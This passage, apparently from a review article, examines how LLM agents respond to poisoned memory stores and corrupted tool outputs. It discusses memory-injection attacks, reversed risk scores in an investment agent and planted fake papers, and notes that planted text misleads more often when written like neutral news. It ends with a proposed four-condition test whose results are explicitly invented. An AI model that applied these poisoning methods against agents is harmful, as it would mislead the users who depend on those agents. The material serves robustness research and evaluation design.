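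Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues probably overstate how much harder it would be to attack a real hospital system with millions of records. The agent retrieves the notes most similar to the question, so records about other patients would rarely displace a false note about this one. A patient with no earlier notes would be nearly as exposed as in the empty store. The experiment was also small, with 50 versions of the attack on a single pair of patients.

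*SMSR* (2026) derives a formal bound on the same dilution effect. But legitimate notes don't always help much. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, the agents had a harmless history in memory, and false notes still determined most of their answers.

Repetition can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Torres and colleagues point out that Zombie Agents, an earlier attack on agents that search the web, worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would have stopped it.

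### Does a lower score mean that the information is gone?

If an agent's accuracy falls from 90% to 20% after its memory fills with errors, it may seem to have lost most of what it knew. Chen and colleagues tested this by building memory stores with a known share of false records and asking each question eight times, with a new random retrieval each time. They compared two measures:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that give the right answer.
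- pass@8 is the share of questions that get at least one right answer in eight attempts.

In stores where at least half of the records were false, pass@8 exceeded pass@1 by 0.383 on average. For example, when 90% of the records were false, Gemma-3-27B gave the right answer in 18.8% of attempts but found it at least once in eight attempts for 62.5% of questions.

The reason is that nobody had deleted the true records. If 90% of a large store is false, eight randomly chosen records include at least one true record with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%. The agent can therefore still find the truth, but it doesn't do so reliably. Chen and colleagues write the ordinary score as

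$$\text{score} = C \times s$$

where $C$ is the share of questions the agent can answer at all and $s$ is how consistently it gives that answer. For Gemma, $C$ is 0.625 and $s$ is $0.188/0.625$, or about 0.3. An ordinary test would report 0.188 and hide the difference.

A gap between the two measures is unsurprising by itself, because any unreliable agent does better with eight attempts than with one. If Gemma had an 18.8% chance of success on every attempt at every question, it would answer 81% of questions correctly at least once. But the questions were about invented companies, and the models could hardly have guessed an exact figure, so the right answers must have come from the store. The pass@8 values for individual models are all multiples of one eighth, so each was probably calculated from only a few questions.

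The result also has limited practical value unless the agent can tell which answer is right. If the payment agent answers "60 days" seven times and "30 days" once, a majority vote would choose 60. The correct answer, 30, helps only if it prompts the agent to open the contract.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to stores that never delete anything. If the agent had overwritten its only correct note, repeating the question any number of times wouldn't recover it.

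### AgentDrift

*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the harm came from reading false data or from a changed memory. The agents gave investment advice to ten users in 23-step dialogues. Each dialogue ran once with correct tools and once with corrupted ones, using the same user messages. The researchers tested seven models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

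At every step, the agent looked up ten stocks, each with a risk score from 1 to 5, and recommended a few of them. The corrupted market tool reversed the scores, so Tesla's changed from 5 to 1, and altered other figures to match. It also added a highly speculative fund labelled as low-risk, and the news tool returned three false headlines. In the clean run, Claude recommended stocks such as Verizon and Procter & Gamble to one cautious user who wanted steady income. In the corrupted run, it recommended Amazon, 3M and a property company to the same user, all with a true risk score of 4.

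The agents kept recommending unsuitable products throughout the 23 steps. But the tools returned false data at every step, so this doesn't show whether the agents would have recovered with correct data.

#### Reading false data or remembering it

Each step began with a fresh context, and only a small memory carried over, containing the user's risk tolerance, goals and constraints, and the latest recommendations. The researchers could therefore combine false tool results with the memory from the clean run, or correct results with the memory from the corrupted run. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

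| Tool results | Memory | Steps with an unsuitable product | Difference from the clean run's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Clean | 78.3% | 0.174 (a second clean run) |
| False | Clean | 94.8% | 0.314 |
| Correct | Corrupted | 83.0% | 0.186 |
| False | Corrupted | 92.6% | 0.384 |

The last column compares the order and content of two recommendation lists, where 0 means they are identical. False data alone raised the share of steps with an unsuitable product by 16.5 percentage points, and corrupted memory alone raised it by 4.7. Most of the harm therefore came from false data the agent was reading at the time, and would presumably stop once the tools were fixed.

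The paper's headline finding, that 65% to 93% of steps contained an unsuitable product, overstates the harm from the corruption. With correct tools, the figure was already 46% to 78%, partly because there were only ten stocks and a single risky one made the whole list count as unsuitable. For Claude, the corruption added 14.3 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that memory contributed substantially to the changes in recommendations, because corrupted memory alone produced 49% of the full difference (0.186 of 0.384). But two clean runs differed by 0.174. After subtracting this variation, corrupted memory accounts for only 0.012 of the remaining 0.210, or about 6%. The false headlines seem to have a similarly weak effect, since they alone produced a difference of 0.176. Wu and colleagues call this significant because it is above zero, but it is almost the same as the difference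 between two clean runs.

However, the design may understate how much damage memory can do. The agent chose goals and constraints from fixed lists, so it couldn't save a note such as "Tesla is a low-risk stock". An agent with free-text notes could have carried that error into later steps.

Even this small memory sometimes changed in a lasting way. One user began with a low risk tolerance. By step 3, the agent in the corrupted run had changed the recorded tolerance to moderate, partly because it treated its own earlier recommendations as evidence of what the user wanted. When the user chose Tesla at step 12, the agent raised the tolerance to moderate in the clean run and to high in the corrupted run. It stayed one level higher in the corrupted run until the end.

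When the researchers corrupted only a quarter of the steps, the correct steps rarely reversed changes to the memory. But those steps didn't directly correct the memory, because a correct risk score for Tesla doesn't indicate how much risk the user wants.

#### Why the ranking score missed the harm

Researchers often evaluate recommendations with a score called NDCG, which is high if the most useful products are near the top of the list. It divides the following sum by its highest possible value:

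$$\sum_k \frac{\text{usefulness of the product in position } k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

In this dataset, a product's usefulness rating was the same for every user. Risky stocks had ratings similar to safe ones, so replacing Verizon with Amazon hardly changed the score, even for a cautious user. Claude scored 0.744 with correct tools and 0.723 with corrupted ones. Across the seven models, the average ratio of corrupted to clean scores ranged from 0.99 to 1.25, so by the score alone, some models did better with corrupted tools.

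Wu and colleagues then took the user's needs into account by setting a product's usefulness to zero if it was too risky for the user. This made the harm visible. Claude's score now fell from 0.467 to 0.290, and the seven ratios fell to between 0.51 and 0.74.

The agents' own text also gave little warning. Claude noted the reversed scale in about 5 of 230 steps but still accepted the altered figures. The researchers found no sign that any other model had detected the reversal.

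### Right answers that hide a problem

An agent may answer correctly after a false input only because it could have answered without any input, which a no-feedback control can reveal. Zhan and colleagues saw signs of this in the records of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often noted that well-known papers were missing from the search results and relied on its prior knowledge. This behaviour is useful, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle a false claim about a private contract.

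An agent can also look robust because it barely uses its tools. Llama-3-70B retrieved a fake paper in only 5.6% of runs, but it opened a paper and followed a reference in just 8 of 450 runs, and reached a fake paper in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating such agents as "untested rather than robust".

Likewise, a memory system can look safe because it stores nothing. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to rate how trustworthy each new note was. The filter rejected all 23 notes that reached it, including legitimate ones, so no false notes got through. When Gemini 2.0 Flash did the rating, the filter accepted 82 notes with the highest possible trust score, 54 of them from the attacker.

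Silent recovery can also pass for full recovery, although the agent may still trust the faulty source.

An agent can also have the right evidence and still not recover. In the e-commerce tests by Zhang and colleagues, one agent called the tool again and received the correct value, then replaced it with a wrong one while reasoning and failed the task. The researchers therefore record separately whether an agent has obtained the correct value and whether it solves the task.

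A single recovery rate can also hide differences that offset each other. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Because the two groups recovered at similar rates, neither difference was visible in the final result.

### A test with four conditions

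A better test would run the same agent under four conditions:

- **Never corrupted:** the agent receives only correct information.
- **No feedback:** the agent runs as usual, but its tools return no evidence about the task.
- **Corrupted, then clean:** the first result is false and all later ones are correct.
- **Always corrupted:** every result repeats the false claim.

The HotpotQA experiment by Zhang and colleagues compared conditions much like these, but it ended when the agent answered. To find lingering effects, researchers would also need to question the agent after a delay, then reset its memory and test it again.

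In the payment case, each agent would start with a memory store full of genuine notes about the company's suppliers. It would look up one supplier's payment term and calculate how much the company will pay that supplier in March. In the never-corrupted runs, the first search would return nothing, so these agents would receive as many correct documents as the agents that received a false document first.

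The false and correct documents should also be written in a similar style. Zhan and colleagues found that planted passages misled agents in 54.8% of cases when they read like neutral news reports and 36.9% when they read like rumours. Agents were about twice as likely to reject a true claim if it was cautiously worded. Following a confident falsehood with a hesitant correction would therefore overstate the damage.

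After 20 unrelated tasks, the researchers would start a new session and ask for the payment term and the March payment. They would question saved copies of the agent, because a question might prompt the agent to check its notes. If the agent didn't answer correctly, they would record whether it repeated the false claim, made a different error or refused to answer. Finally, they would erase the context and memory store, give every agent the contract and the invoice, and ask about the March payment again.

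The table gives invented results for 200 runs in each condition. The figures are the percentages of correct answers.

| Condition | Payment term, end of task | Payment term, after the delay | March payment, after the delay | March payment, after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never corrupted | 96% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| No feedback | 40% | 40% | 37% | 92% |
| Corrupted, then clean | 93% | 84% | 66% | 92% |
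| Always corrupted | 5% | 6% | 5% | 93% |

At the end of the task, the agents that received a correction score 3 points lower than the never-corrupted agents, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 runs. A test that measured only this final score would show full recovery. The no-feedback agents are right 40% of the time because 30 days is a common payment term and easy to guess. Guessing can't explain the corrected agents' score of 93%, so they must have used the clean evidence.

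After the delay, the gap for the payment term grows to 11 points. The error has recurred in some agents, which went back to an old note that says 60 days. The 26-point gap for the March payment is residue, because many agents corrected the payment term but not the calculation based on it.

In this invented example, all four groups score about the same after the reset, so the damage was in the context or the memory store, and the model could still do the task. The researchers would have to check the payment system separately for orders with the wrong date.

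The always-corrupted agents had not seen the contract before the reset, which could explain why they looked permanently damaged until then. The reset also erased their false notes, so we can't tell from their later success whether the contract alone would have been enough. The researchers could test this by giving the contract to saved copies of these agents without resetting them. If the copies then scored about 90%, the error had lasted only because no correction had arrived.

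The researchers could test the corrected agents in the same way by giving them more correct documents before the reset. If the 26-point gap shrank with each document, the agents would only need more clean evidence. If the gap stayed at 26 points after both five and twenty documents but disappeared after the reset, that would be strong evidence of permanent damage in the context or memory store.
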